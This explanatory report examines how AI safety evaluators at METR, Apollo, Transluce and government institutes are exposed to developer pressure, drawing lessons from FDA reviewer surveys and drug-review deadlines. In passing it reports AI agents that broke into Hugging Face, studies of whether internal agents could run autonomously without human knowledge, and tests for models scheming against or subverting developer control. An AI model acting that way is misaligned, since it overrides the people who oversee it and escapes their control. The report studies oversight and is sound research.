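# Protecting Individual AI Safety Evaluators from Developer Pressure

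## Who evaluates AI models and what developers control

AI safety evaluation means testing AI models and their safeguards for dangerous abilities and behavior. Testers might check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it can secretly work against the people who run it. Developers, the companies that build the models, do much of this testing themselves. Since 2023, governments and independent groups have tested the models as well. An evaluator is a person who does this testing or reviews a developer's safety claims, and an evaluation body is the evaluator's employer.

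An evaluator's findings can delay or restrict a product or embarrass the company selling it, and that company usually decides what the evaluator gets to see. This combination puts evaluators under pressure. Regulators of drugs, chemicals, aircraft, nuclear plants and banks have faced a version of this problem for decades, so their record is the obvious place to look for protections that work.

### Three settings

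Some evaluators work for governments. Britain's AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has been building its testing team since November 2023. It studies how models could be misused, how they affect society, how well they act on their own, and how easily users can get around their safeguards. According to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute starts with quick automated tests and moves to slower manual work if the results look worrying. In the slowest tests, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model by hand, which can take several weeks. The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science too young.

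Its American counterpart is CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and CAISI until autumn 2026. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union that publishes shared testing guidance, such as *Best Practice*.

Third-party evaluators work outside both the developer and the government. METR, a nonprofit, measures what AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk reports. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer. Transluce, a nonprofit lab, studies how models behave, and SecureBio covers biological risks. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, alongside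 the US and UK institutes. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

Embedded evaluators, the newest group, come from an outside body but work inside a developer, with access that can come close to an employee's. The case for them is largely that they can test models earlier. Apollo Research, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), points out that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then the company may have been using the model internally for a long time, and some of the worst risks arise during that use. Apollo's example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier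 in development than any final test. Many risks also depend on the company's own monitoring and procedures, which a tester working from outside can hardly examine.

### One evaluation from start to finish

METR's review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI is a useful example because METR was unusually frank about the terms of the review. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not make such an operation hard to shut down.

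The developer controls nearly everything about an evaluator's access. Each of the four companies agreed to take part and gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working through a problem). Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. These terms were generous compared with OpenAI's usual ones, which *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes. By default, testers get models that are ready for the public, and OpenAI gives deeper access where it judges that an evaluation needs it. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator who objected to those terms could not freely make them public.

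Testing followed over four weeks from mid-February. METR ran its own evaluations on the shared models, so it did not have to take a company's word for that part of the evidence. It did for much of the rest, since outsiders mostly have to ask a company how it monitors its agents. In SecureBio's trial review of the chemical and biological section of an Anthropic risk report, the reviewers worked from the unredacted report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. Anthropic cooperated a great deal, but the reviewers' picture of the company still came from the company itself.

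METR then wrote a private report for each participant, and the participants decided which non-public information could appear in the public report. Until a company approved any such disclosure, it could leave the exercise silently, for any reason. A developer that disliked its private report could therefore have left without readers of the public report knowing it had taken part.

METR sent the four companies a draft of the public report a week before the planned publication date. It described this as notice and did not ask for approval, though it made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to comments. The companies could redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves. They had no right to block publication, which was a new arrangement. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain reports for approval, and the contract terms that OpenAI published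 in November 2025 required testers to get written approval before publishing anything.

The developers had given up a good deal of control at the last step but kept it at the earlier ones, and METR says this mattered. METR's work depends on good relations with the companies, and it says this influenced the design of the exercise, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A reader commenting on METR's summary drew the natural inference that the "evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR stands by its conclusions, and nothing in its account suggests that any company made a threat.

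### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged on September 12 to do the same. Both companies have since given evaluators access, but on rather different terms.

| Evaluators | People and time | Subject | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
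| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, announced October 15 | Anthropic's level of risk, incidents, and how its safeguards work in practice | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months | Whether models subvert their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved training versions, training records, monitoring systems, researchers |
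| METR at OpenAI | First of two intended assessments | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Saved versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and transcripts |
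| Goodfire at OpenAI | A team of interpretability researchers | The internal workings of models during training | Model internals, which the team analyzes on Goodfire's own platform |

Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders and lets them publish conclusions. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the terms for the METR team, which has Anthropic hardware and desks. Anthropic withholds a few categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. It withholds the architecture because evaluators also work with rival companies and could leak it by accident, but it will make exceptions where the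 architecture matters to a risk. Otherwise, it encourages its employees to talk to the team as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. The rest of METR's staff are not allowed to share in the team's work.

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers, and so far only METR's team is in the top tier. An evaluator in the lowest tier sees only what Anthropic selects for a narrow question and needs the company's approval to publish. In the upper two tiers, Anthropic cannot veto publication, though it can require redactions within set categories.

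OpenAI announced its four agreements on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each covers a defined piece of work, and OpenAI keeps more decisions for itself. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves individual Transluce staff members, whom it can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and decides on any request for further access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

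Apollo's team can talk to OpenAI's researchers, but it cannot publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls its right to explain such limits publicly essential to the deal. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), he welcomes the four agreements but says they fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's own description makes that hard to dispute, although Transluce expects broader access in a second round in early 2027.

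### Permission and law

All of these arrangements exist because a developer agreed to them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, but the terms do not remove the objection, and Anthropic itself describes the arrangement as voluntary. Backing out is now harder, however, because a company that expelled six evaluators after announcing their arrival would have to explain why, whereas it could quietly decline a request for access without explanation.

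Few laws require developers to admit outside evaluators. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to rules that include California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The California act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, but it does not require them to admit any. Developers that sign the voluntary EU code commit to having independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions, such as when they cannot find anyone qualified.

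The EU's AI Act places the firmest duty on developers to give evaluators access. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, and to fine a developer that refuses access. These powers help only the evaluators the Commission sends, not, for example, a METR employee in San Francisco.

Anthropic compares its METR team to the examiners whom supervisors station inside the largest banks. The comparison fairly describes the team's access, but bank examiners have more authority. An American bank must by law open its books to its examiners, and their agency can order it to stop a practice. Similarly, a company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so the company must wait while a reviewer has an unanswered question. METR's team can publish what it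 finds but has no further power. EconoTimes, in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), reports that Anthropic aims to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

This difference affects how well lessons from older industries apply to AI evaluation. A drug company has much to gain from changing a reviewer's mind, because the reviewer's agency can keep the product off the market. An AI developer has less to gain from changing the mind of an evaluator at METR. Regulators may well have faced heavier pressure than AI evaluators do today, but the companies they reviewed could not cut off their access.

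### Correction and pressure

Developers are often right when they object to a draft, because they know their systems better than outside evaluators do and evaluations can contain ordinary mistakes. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model is bad at hacking, and the developer replies that the test ran with a key tool switched off. The evaluator reruns the test and the score changes. An evaluation body that refused such comments would publish more errors. Now suppose the developer has no complaint about the test but mentions that it is reconsidering who will get access to its next model, and the evaluator softens the wording. The first change is a correction because it was based on new evidence, while the second is a response to a possible consequence for the evaluator.

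*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review from October 2026, shows no obvious sign of developer pressure. It was done under older terms that let Anthropic veto or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing. Anthropic's comments led to small wording changes and a better method, but they didn't change any conclusions. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave Anthropic's safeguards little of the credit, which was not flattering to the company. This is the evaluators' own account, and it covers only what happened once they had a draft.

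The claims that METR dropped from its spring report are harder to classify. An evaluator can properly cut a claim because its support is weak, but not to stay on good terms with a developer, and METR acknowledges that its relationships influenced this sort of decision. Both reasons can be present, and the evaluator may not know which one decided it. The evaluator can check by asking whether the same comment would have had the same effect coming from someone with no power over future access.

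A change of view prompted by new evidence can still reflect the developer's influence, because the developer chooses which evidence to supply. It can share a document that answers a criticism and withhold one that supports it. It therefore helps when evaluators record what they relied on. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers another Anthropic report, METR lists a version with five passages that the public did not see, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR also tries to mark where non-public evidence informed a conclusion. Such records show readers what kind of material lay behind a change of view, though readers often cannot check the material itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most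 informative.

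## How pressure changes what an evaluator reports

An evaluator who finds a damaging test result can open the report with it, mention it as a limitation near the end, or leave it out. Someone who fears the developer's reaction can choose a milder version without writing anything false.

### A model of the choice

A simple model helps to show which protections might change that choice. It is only an illustration: the numbers are invented, and it doesn't come from any study. Suppose an evaluator has reached an adverse finding, meaning a conclusion that could delay, restrict or embarrass a developer's product. The evaluator reports it in full when

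c + qD > pL + G

and softens it otherwise. On the left are the reasons to report in full. The value the evaluator places on accuracy is c, the chance that someone exposes a softened report is q, and the cost of exposure to the evaluator is D. On the right are the reasons to soften. The chance that full reporting brings retaliation (harm to the evaluator's job, career or legal position) is p, and the loss from retaliation is L. G is the gain the evaluator gives up by reporting in full, such as a job offer from the developer.

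Take c = 10, q = 0.1, D = 100, p = 0.3, L = 80 and G = 10. The left side comes to 10 + 0.1 × 100 = 20, and the right side to 0.3 × 80 + 10 = 34. This evaluator cares about accuracy and softens the finding anyway. Here is what happens if one number changes at a time:

| Change | Reasons to report in full | Reasons to soften | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 34 | Softened |
| Chance of exposure (q) rises to 0.3 | 40 | 34 | Full report |
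| Chance of retaliation (p) falls to 0.1 | 20 | 18 | Full report |
| Loss from retaliation (L) falls to 30 | 20 | 19 | Full report |
| Job offer disappears (G = 0) | 20 | 24 | Softened |

Removing the job offer isn't enough here, because the fear of retaliation alone outweighs the left side. It does make the other protections easier to achieve, because the evaluator will then report in full if the chance of retaliation is below 25%, rather than the 12.5% required with the offer. The ranking depends on the numbers. For someone with a secure post and the prospect of a very well-paid job, the offer could easily be the largest term.

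Most protections that regulators have tried affect one of these terms. Job security reduces L, anonymity reduces p, records of dissent raise q, and limits on job offers reduce G. Some affect more than one. Anonymity, for example, may also reduce D, since exposure harms an unnamed author less.

The evaluator's own estimate of each number is what matters. A developer that has never punished anyone can still get softened reports if evaluators think it might punish them. In AI evaluation, the evaluator's employer would also bear much of the loss, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their employer's access to future models. Guaranteeing the evaluator's own job would not remove that pressure.

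In the model, softening is also all or nothing, but in practice an evaluator can soften a report a few words at a time. Each small change is easy to defend as an editorial judgment, which keeps the chance of exposure low. METR made changes of about this size when it left some unflattering claims out of its spring report.

### Bias that evaluators do not notice

The model's main weakness is that it describes a deliberate choice. People with a conflict of interest often slant their judgment without realizing it, and then they never weigh the consequences.

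Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, ran three experiments on this. The first involved 139 professional auditors at one of the Big Four accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five accounting problems that the rules did not clearly settle and decided whether the company's accounts complied. Half were told that the company had hired them as its outside auditor. The other half were asked to imagine working for a potential investor in the company.

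Auditors in the first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time, and those in the second 21%. There was no real client or fee, and the auditors didn't have to justify their answers. They also had good reason to guard against bias, because they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice.

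The gap of eight percentage points is modest, and the groups did not differ significantly when the auditors gave their own view of the right accounting. Still, it is a little worrying that such a weak cue had any effect on professionals. Changing the order of the two questions made no significant difference, which suggests that having auditors commit to their own answer before ruling on the company's may not help.

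This experiment can't show whether the auditors knew they were being lenient. The second experiment comes closer to showing this. Its 112 participants were members of the public, in groups of four made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone received the same information about a company for sale. The agents first advised their clients in reports that both sides could see. Each agent then gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of professors.

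Agents who had only been arguing the client's case in public could now earn money by setting it aside, but on average their private estimates still favored their clients. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents also misjudged how much their role had influenced them. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

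The researchers also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some relied on the client to reward them with future business, roughly like an evaluation body hoping to see a developer's next model. The prospect of future business affected what agents wrote in public. They seldom endorsed the client's figure unchanged, and most of their suggested changes pushed it further in the client's favor. But the pay scheme did not significantly affect the private estimates. Even agents on a flat fee, who gained nothing by siding with their clients, gave private estimates that favored them.

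In the third experiment, every agent received a flat fee, and the researchers varied how well agents knew their clients. Agents who never met their client were off by $1.4 million in the client's favor and the rest by $3.5 million, but the difference could have been due to chance. Each of these experiments had only 56 agents, spread over six conditions, so a moderate effect of money or friendship would have been easy to miss.

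These results apply only partly to AI evaluation. Unlike AI evaluators, the agents had started out as advocates, and $3 is a small reward for accuracy. The auditors are a closer match, though AI evaluators probably face more ambiguous cases than auditors do because AI evaluation has few settled standards.

Moore and colleagues argue that tougher penalties are a poor answer to this kind of bias, since people cannot correct a slant they underestimate. In the model, raising q or D deters only an evaluator who knows there is something to expose. Because the bias is underestimated, even an honest evaluator who asks whether a comment would have carried as much weight from someone with no power over future access could get the wrong answer. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, an earlier paper by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), uses the term "moral seduction" for the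 way conflicts of interest compromise professionals who are often unaware of it.

### How often government scientists report pressure

To find out how often working scientists come under pressure, one has to ask them. The most useful survey for this purpose is in the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003). The office is the internal watchdog of the US health department, and it surveyed the people who review new drugs at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most of the other surveys come from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group that lists ten of them in *Surveys of Scientists at Federal Agencies*, going back to 2005. The response rates vary a great deal:

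| Group surveyed | Surveys sent or people eligible | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA drug reviewers, 2002 | About 846 | 401 | 47% |
| FDA scientists, 2006 | 5,918 | 997 | 17% |
| Environmental Protection Agency scientists, 2007 | Nearly 5,500 | 1,586 | 29% |
| FDA scientists, 2011 | 7,043 | 997 | 14% |
| Scientists at 16 federal agencies, 2018 | 63,126 | 4,211 | 7% |
| Scientists at six federal agencies, 2022 | 46,616 | 1,828 | 4% |

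Of the drug reviewers who answered the survey, 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug, or recommend its approval, despite reservations about its safety, effectiveness or quality. Even if none of the reviewers who didn't respond had felt such pressure, about one in twelve of all the reviewers surveyed would have. The inspector general reported the 18% figure in a single sentence, in a passage about workload, and left it out of the executive summary.

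The figure does not distinguish between sources of pressure. A reviewer whose supervisor wanted to meet a deadline and a reviewer who had taken an angry call from a drug company could both have answered yes. The figure also includes reviewers who resisted the pressure, so it cannot show how many reviews changed because of it.

Many reviewers found it hard to disagree. In the same survey, 21% saw little or no room for differing scientific opinions. The *FDA Scientist Survey Summary* from Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), an alliance of government staff, also reports that 38% thought the FDA had few or no adequate procedures for handling scientific disagreements. In a 2000 survey by the FDA's own drug center, a third of respondents did not feel comfortable expressing a differing opinion. That result is harder to attribute to an unhappy minority, since 136 of the 188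 randomly chosen reviewers replied.

On the other hand, 78% of the inspector general's respondents were confident in the FDA's decisions about whether drugs work, and 64% in its decisions about whether they are safe. Some reviewers evidently felt that the agency made it hard to object but still thought its decisions were mostly right.

The 2006 survey went to a much broader group of FDA scientists, including people who worked on food and medical devices. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *2006 UCS and PEER Survey of U.S. Food and Drug Administration Scientists* reports that 145 of them had been asked, for non-scientific reasons, to inappropriately leave out or alter technical information or their conclusions in an FDA document. Chemistry World's *Hundreds of EPA researchers say they were told to alter their work* gives this as roughly 18% of the nearly 1,000 scientists who responded. That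 is slightly wrong, because 145 is 15% of everyone who answered the question and 18% only if the 178 people who answered "not applicable" are excluded. The match with the inspector general's 18% is a coincidence, since that figure comes from a different question put to a different group.

The 145 scientists are about 2.5% of those who received the survey. Few recipients replied, so the true share could be much higher, but there is no way to know by how much. The FDA called the survey highly unscientific and objected to leading questions. Its objection to the wording has some merit, because several questions asked whether someone had acted "inappropriately" without defining the word.

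Some comparisons within the 2006 survey are more informative than the totals because they depend less on who replied. For example, 163 scientists said that FDA decision makers had explicitly asked them to give incomplete, inaccurate or misleading information to the public, industry, the media or senior officials, while 204 felt that decision makers implicitly expected it. A rule against improper requests would therefore miss much of the pressure these scientists described.

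Only one question was directly about companies. In response, 461 scientists said they knew of at least a few cases in which commercial interests had inappropriately changed, or tried to change, an FDA decision. Many of them may have had the same famous dispute in mind, so this is not a count of cases. The questions about personal experience were mostly about the agency's own decision makers. If a company complains to a manager who then pressures a scientist, the scientist may never know that the pressure came from the company.

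Fear of retaliation was more common than any specific request. In 2006, 357 FDA scientists, 36% of those who answered, disagreed that they could openly raise public health concerns inside the agency without fear of retaliation. In 2011, 244 disagreed on a similar question, with the same number of replies, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Voices of Scientists at the FDA* (2012). In the model, this fear directly affects p, whether or not the agency would really have punished anyone.

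The Union of Concerned Scientists' survey of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), *Interference at the EPA* (2008), had the most alarming headline figure, with 60% of respondents reporting at least one incident of political interference in the previous five years. The survey counted many kinds of incidents as interference, including unusual delays to press releases and officials misrepresenting scientists' findings. Only 7% said that someone had frequently or occasionally directed them to inappropriately exclude or alter technical information in a document, which is close to the FDA figure for the year before. Sixteen percent had frequently or occasionally seen colleagues object, resign or leave a project because of pressure to change findings.

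Interference was also very uneven across the EPA. The lowest and highest rates were both in units of its research office, with 39% of respondents reporting interference at a laboratory studying health and environmental effects and 84% at the National Center for Environmental Assessment. Rates were also high in the offices with regulatory duties. This fits the idea that people whose work feeds into decisions about particular products or pollutants face more pressure than people doing general research. If so, an agency-wide average understates the pressure on the most exposed staff, and AI evaluators who judge a named model before its release are closer to that group.

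Later surveys are much harder to use. *A Survey of Federal Scientists* (Larson and Connor, 2018) reports that in 2018, 354 of 9,378 eligible scientists replied at the FDA and 449 of 14,856 at the EPA. Some people told the survey staff that they could not take part without a supervisor's permission, and others cited agency rules against unofficial surveys. Frightened scientists may have stayed away, which would make the problem look smaller than it is, but scientists with grievances may have been especially keen to reply, which would make it look larger.

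Tim Whitehouse runs PEER, which helped with the union's 2006 survey. In *Scientific Integrity Is Not a Popularity Contest*, he doubts that the small, self-selected group who answered the 2022 survey was representative. One suggested reason for the low response was that the union had written to scientists at their government email addresses, a risky channel for anyone with a complaint. Among those who replied, a quarter at the FDA and 31% at the EPA said that someone had asked or told them to omit politically contentious words from their work. These answers concern political pressure, so they are weak evidence about pressure from companies.

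Together, the surveys strongly suggest that pressure on government reviewers is not rare, but they do not give a reliable rate or show whether it has grown. The 2002 survey of drug reviewers is the best guide, because its response rate was fairly high and its respondents did work much like an AI evaluator's.

### No survey of AI evaluators

Nobody appears to have run a comparable survey of AI evaluators. Of the nearest studies, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) examined how people audit algorithms and the common barriers to effective audits. The interviews for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covered what motivates people to run evaluations and what prevents them. Either study could have turned up accounts of pressure, but neither was designed to measure how often developers apply it.

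More recent work describes the conditions for pressure without counting cases. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that leading AI companies largely control the evaluation process. They cite a 2026 survey about licensed bodies, which some lawmakers want to use to verify AI systems, but the results they report concern where such bodies would be useful. The warning about implicit pressure in *Frontier AI Auditing* is also an argument from incentives. The argument is convincing, and METR's candid account of its own spring review supports it, but one evaluation body's account can't show how common the pressure is, as a survey could.

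Such a survey would be harder to run than the FDA ones. Hundreds of drug reviewers replied to the inspector general, so individual answers could stay anonymous. METR's team inside Anthropic has six people, so if a survey reported that one of them had felt pressure to soften a finding, both companies would have few people to suspect.

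## Deadlines

The inspector general sensibly reported the pressure on drug reviewers in a passage about workload. Supporting a doubt usually takes longer than supporting an approval, so a short deadline makes doubts harder to support, even when the manager who set it doesn't want a particular answer.

Deadlines also bypass most of the protections in the model of the evaluator's choice, such as job security and anonymity, because a deadline can prevent an evaluator from reaching an adverse finding at all. For example, a test may still be running on the day the report is due.

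The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if the evaluation is unfinished when it arrives. In American drug review, unfinished work delays the company, so the company has good reason to answer questions quickly. An AI developer can usually release its model on the planned date whether or not the evaluators have finished. The evaluators therefore have only until that date to find a convincing reason to stop the release, and each day they lose makes them less likely to find one in time.

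### The drug-review clock

Congress created deadlines for drug reviews in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the two decades before, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drug applications, and in 1991 a review took 33 months on average. Under the act, drug companies pay fees that fund more staff, and the FDA promises to decide most applications by a set date. The agency negotiates these promises with the industry.

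The current version, FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, commits the agency to act on 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Priority status is for drugs that would significantly improve on existing treatments. For entirely new drugs, these periods start after 60 days, during which staff decide whether the application is complete enough to review. A company that applies for standard review of such a drug can therefore expect an answer within about a year.

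The FDA can also meet its deadline by sending the company a list of problems to fix, and the drug stays off the market in the meantime. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) points out that a refusal just before the deadline often returns the work to the company at little risk to the agency's reputation.

If the FDA misses the date for a particular drug, it owes the company nothing. No law requires it to meet the deadline, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* noted in 2008. The agency as a whole, however, risks embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay its staff. Once a date has passed, the application can no longer count toward the 90% goal, so the FDA has less reason to hurry. Pink Sheet's *Avoiding Drug Review Limbo* describes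 industry executives asking the FDA to at least give companies a new date when it misses the first.

A company can submit substantial new material, such as the report of a major new safety study, partway through a review. The FDA calls this a major amendment and can move the deadline back by three months in response. In the example above, the new date would be about April 1. The FDA allows only one such extension per round of review. It can also take three more months if it needs to inspect a factory that the company did not list.

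These extensions mostly help drugs that are close to approval. Except in rare circumstances, the FDA is supposed to extend the clock for an amendment only when the new information could lead to approval in the current round. As this rule would suggest, Pink Sheet's *A 3-Month Delay For A Better Label* found that approval overwhelmingly follows such extensions. A reviewer who has all the data but needs more time to think about it doesn't qualify for one.

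### Drugs approved just before the deadline

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before its deadline with others approved between 1993 and 2005. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a boxed warning (the strongest kind on an American drug label) or left the market. They found such problems in 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others.

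The FDA objected almost at once. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the numbers. Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five boxed warnings, but found that the FDA's records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others.

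The correction weakened the result more than it may seem, lowering the odds ratio implied by the percentages from about 5.3 to about 3.4. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two groups, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The counts were also small, with roughly 13 problem drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If three of those 13 were errors, the first group's rate would fall from 15% to 11%.

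Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director at the FDA, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, but the study counted only 88 of its 314 drugs in that group. The two sides evidently counted differently, perhaps because some drugs go through more than one round of review.

In a 2012 follow-up, Carpenter and colleagues used more data and first checked whether deadlines changed the timing of approvals. For 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008, they estimated the chance that a drug still under review would be approved in each month. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, that chance was eight times as high in month 6 as in month 4, and nearly twelve times as high as in month 8. Before the deadlines existed, it was lower in month 6 than in month 4 or month 8. For standard drugs, approvals clustered in month 12 while the deadline was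 12 months, and in month 10 after it moved to 10 months.

They then looked at 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the rest. Their model took account of the disease, the year of submission, priority status, how many drugs already treated the disease, and the company's experience. These are the odds ratios for later problems:

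| Later problem | Odds ratio for drugs approved just before the deadline | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| New boxed warning | 3.27 | Yes |
| A form of the drug discontinued | 1.54 | No |

Drugs approved just before the deadline also had significantly more safety alerts. Because these drugs might have differed from the others from the start, Carpenter and colleagues repeated the analysis on matched groups of similar drugs and got broadly consistent results.

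They suspect that the damage happens in the last weeks, when the FDA consults outside advisers and settles the wording of the label. Staff had complained to the inspector general about a rush at this stage. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go to an advisory committee than earlier drugs. This may have been especially true of drugs approved just before a deadline, but the difference was significant in only one of two statistical models.

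Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist who had answered the 2008 study, also challenged the new one. *Time Enough for Safety*, which he wrote with Schick and Lanthier, argues that the new study left out obvious confounding variables and contained several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding variables, the three found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant."

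An alternative explanation is that troublesome drugs take longer to review, so some would reach the deadline because they were troublesome and would have caused problems even with unlimited time. Carpenter and colleagues could control for a drug's novelty but not for everything that made a reviewer hesitate. Their comparison group also mixed drugs approved early with drugs approved after the deadline. A sharper test would compare drugs approved just before the deadline with those approved just after it. If troublesome drugs explain the pattern, those approved just after the deadline should do at least as badly.

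There is strong evidence for an effect on timing, because the peak moved when the deadline moved and the FDA's own official described the same bunching. An effect on safety is plausible but unproven. Both sides had a stake in the answer, and the result seems to depend on how one classifies a fairly small number of drugs.

### Priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher program, which aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, ran it as a pilot for products that served national priorities such as affordability. By December 2025 staff were raising concerns about politicization, according to Al-Faruque (2025) in *This Week*.

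The most detailed account of pressure on reviewers is *Legal questions swirl around FDA's new expedited drug program*, a January 2026 Associated Press investigation carried by the Independent. It draws on anonymous interviews with seven current or recently departed FDA staff members. Two people involved in the review of Eli Lilly's anti-obesity pill said that company executives had expected approval within two months. That left no time for the usual 60-day check of whether the application was complete. Lilly demanded that the FDA do the check in one week, and they agreed on two weeks.

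Key data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, but reviewers came under pressure to keep the application moving. When they pointed out the gaps at an internal meeting, a senior official replied, "If the science is sound then you can overlook the regulations." A health department spokesman declined to discuss the case but said reviewers could adjust timelines as needed.

In this account, the company's demand and the agency's own target pushed in the same direction. The reviewers also had little power to resist, because a committee of senior officials decided on approval and staff reviewers had no vote. BioCentury's *Memo details Høeg's role in blocking Tzield approval* (2026) describes a later FDA memo that criticized the program for letting political appointees overrule career staff without documenting why.

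In February 2026 Makary added a financial incentive, telling FDA staff that "usually everybody loves money." The agency planned cash bonuses for those who completed drug reviews early (Fortune, 2026). *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the first payments were due in August. A bonus like this raises G in the model of the evaluator's choice. It may reward a quick refusal as much as a quick approval, but a reviewer who finds a problem will probably need more time to document it.

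The FDA was short of staff at the time. Its drug center had lost nearly 20% of its employees, according to the Associated Press's *Takeaways from the AP's report on turmoil* (2026), and *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the program's timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to RAPS's *DIA*, a conference report.

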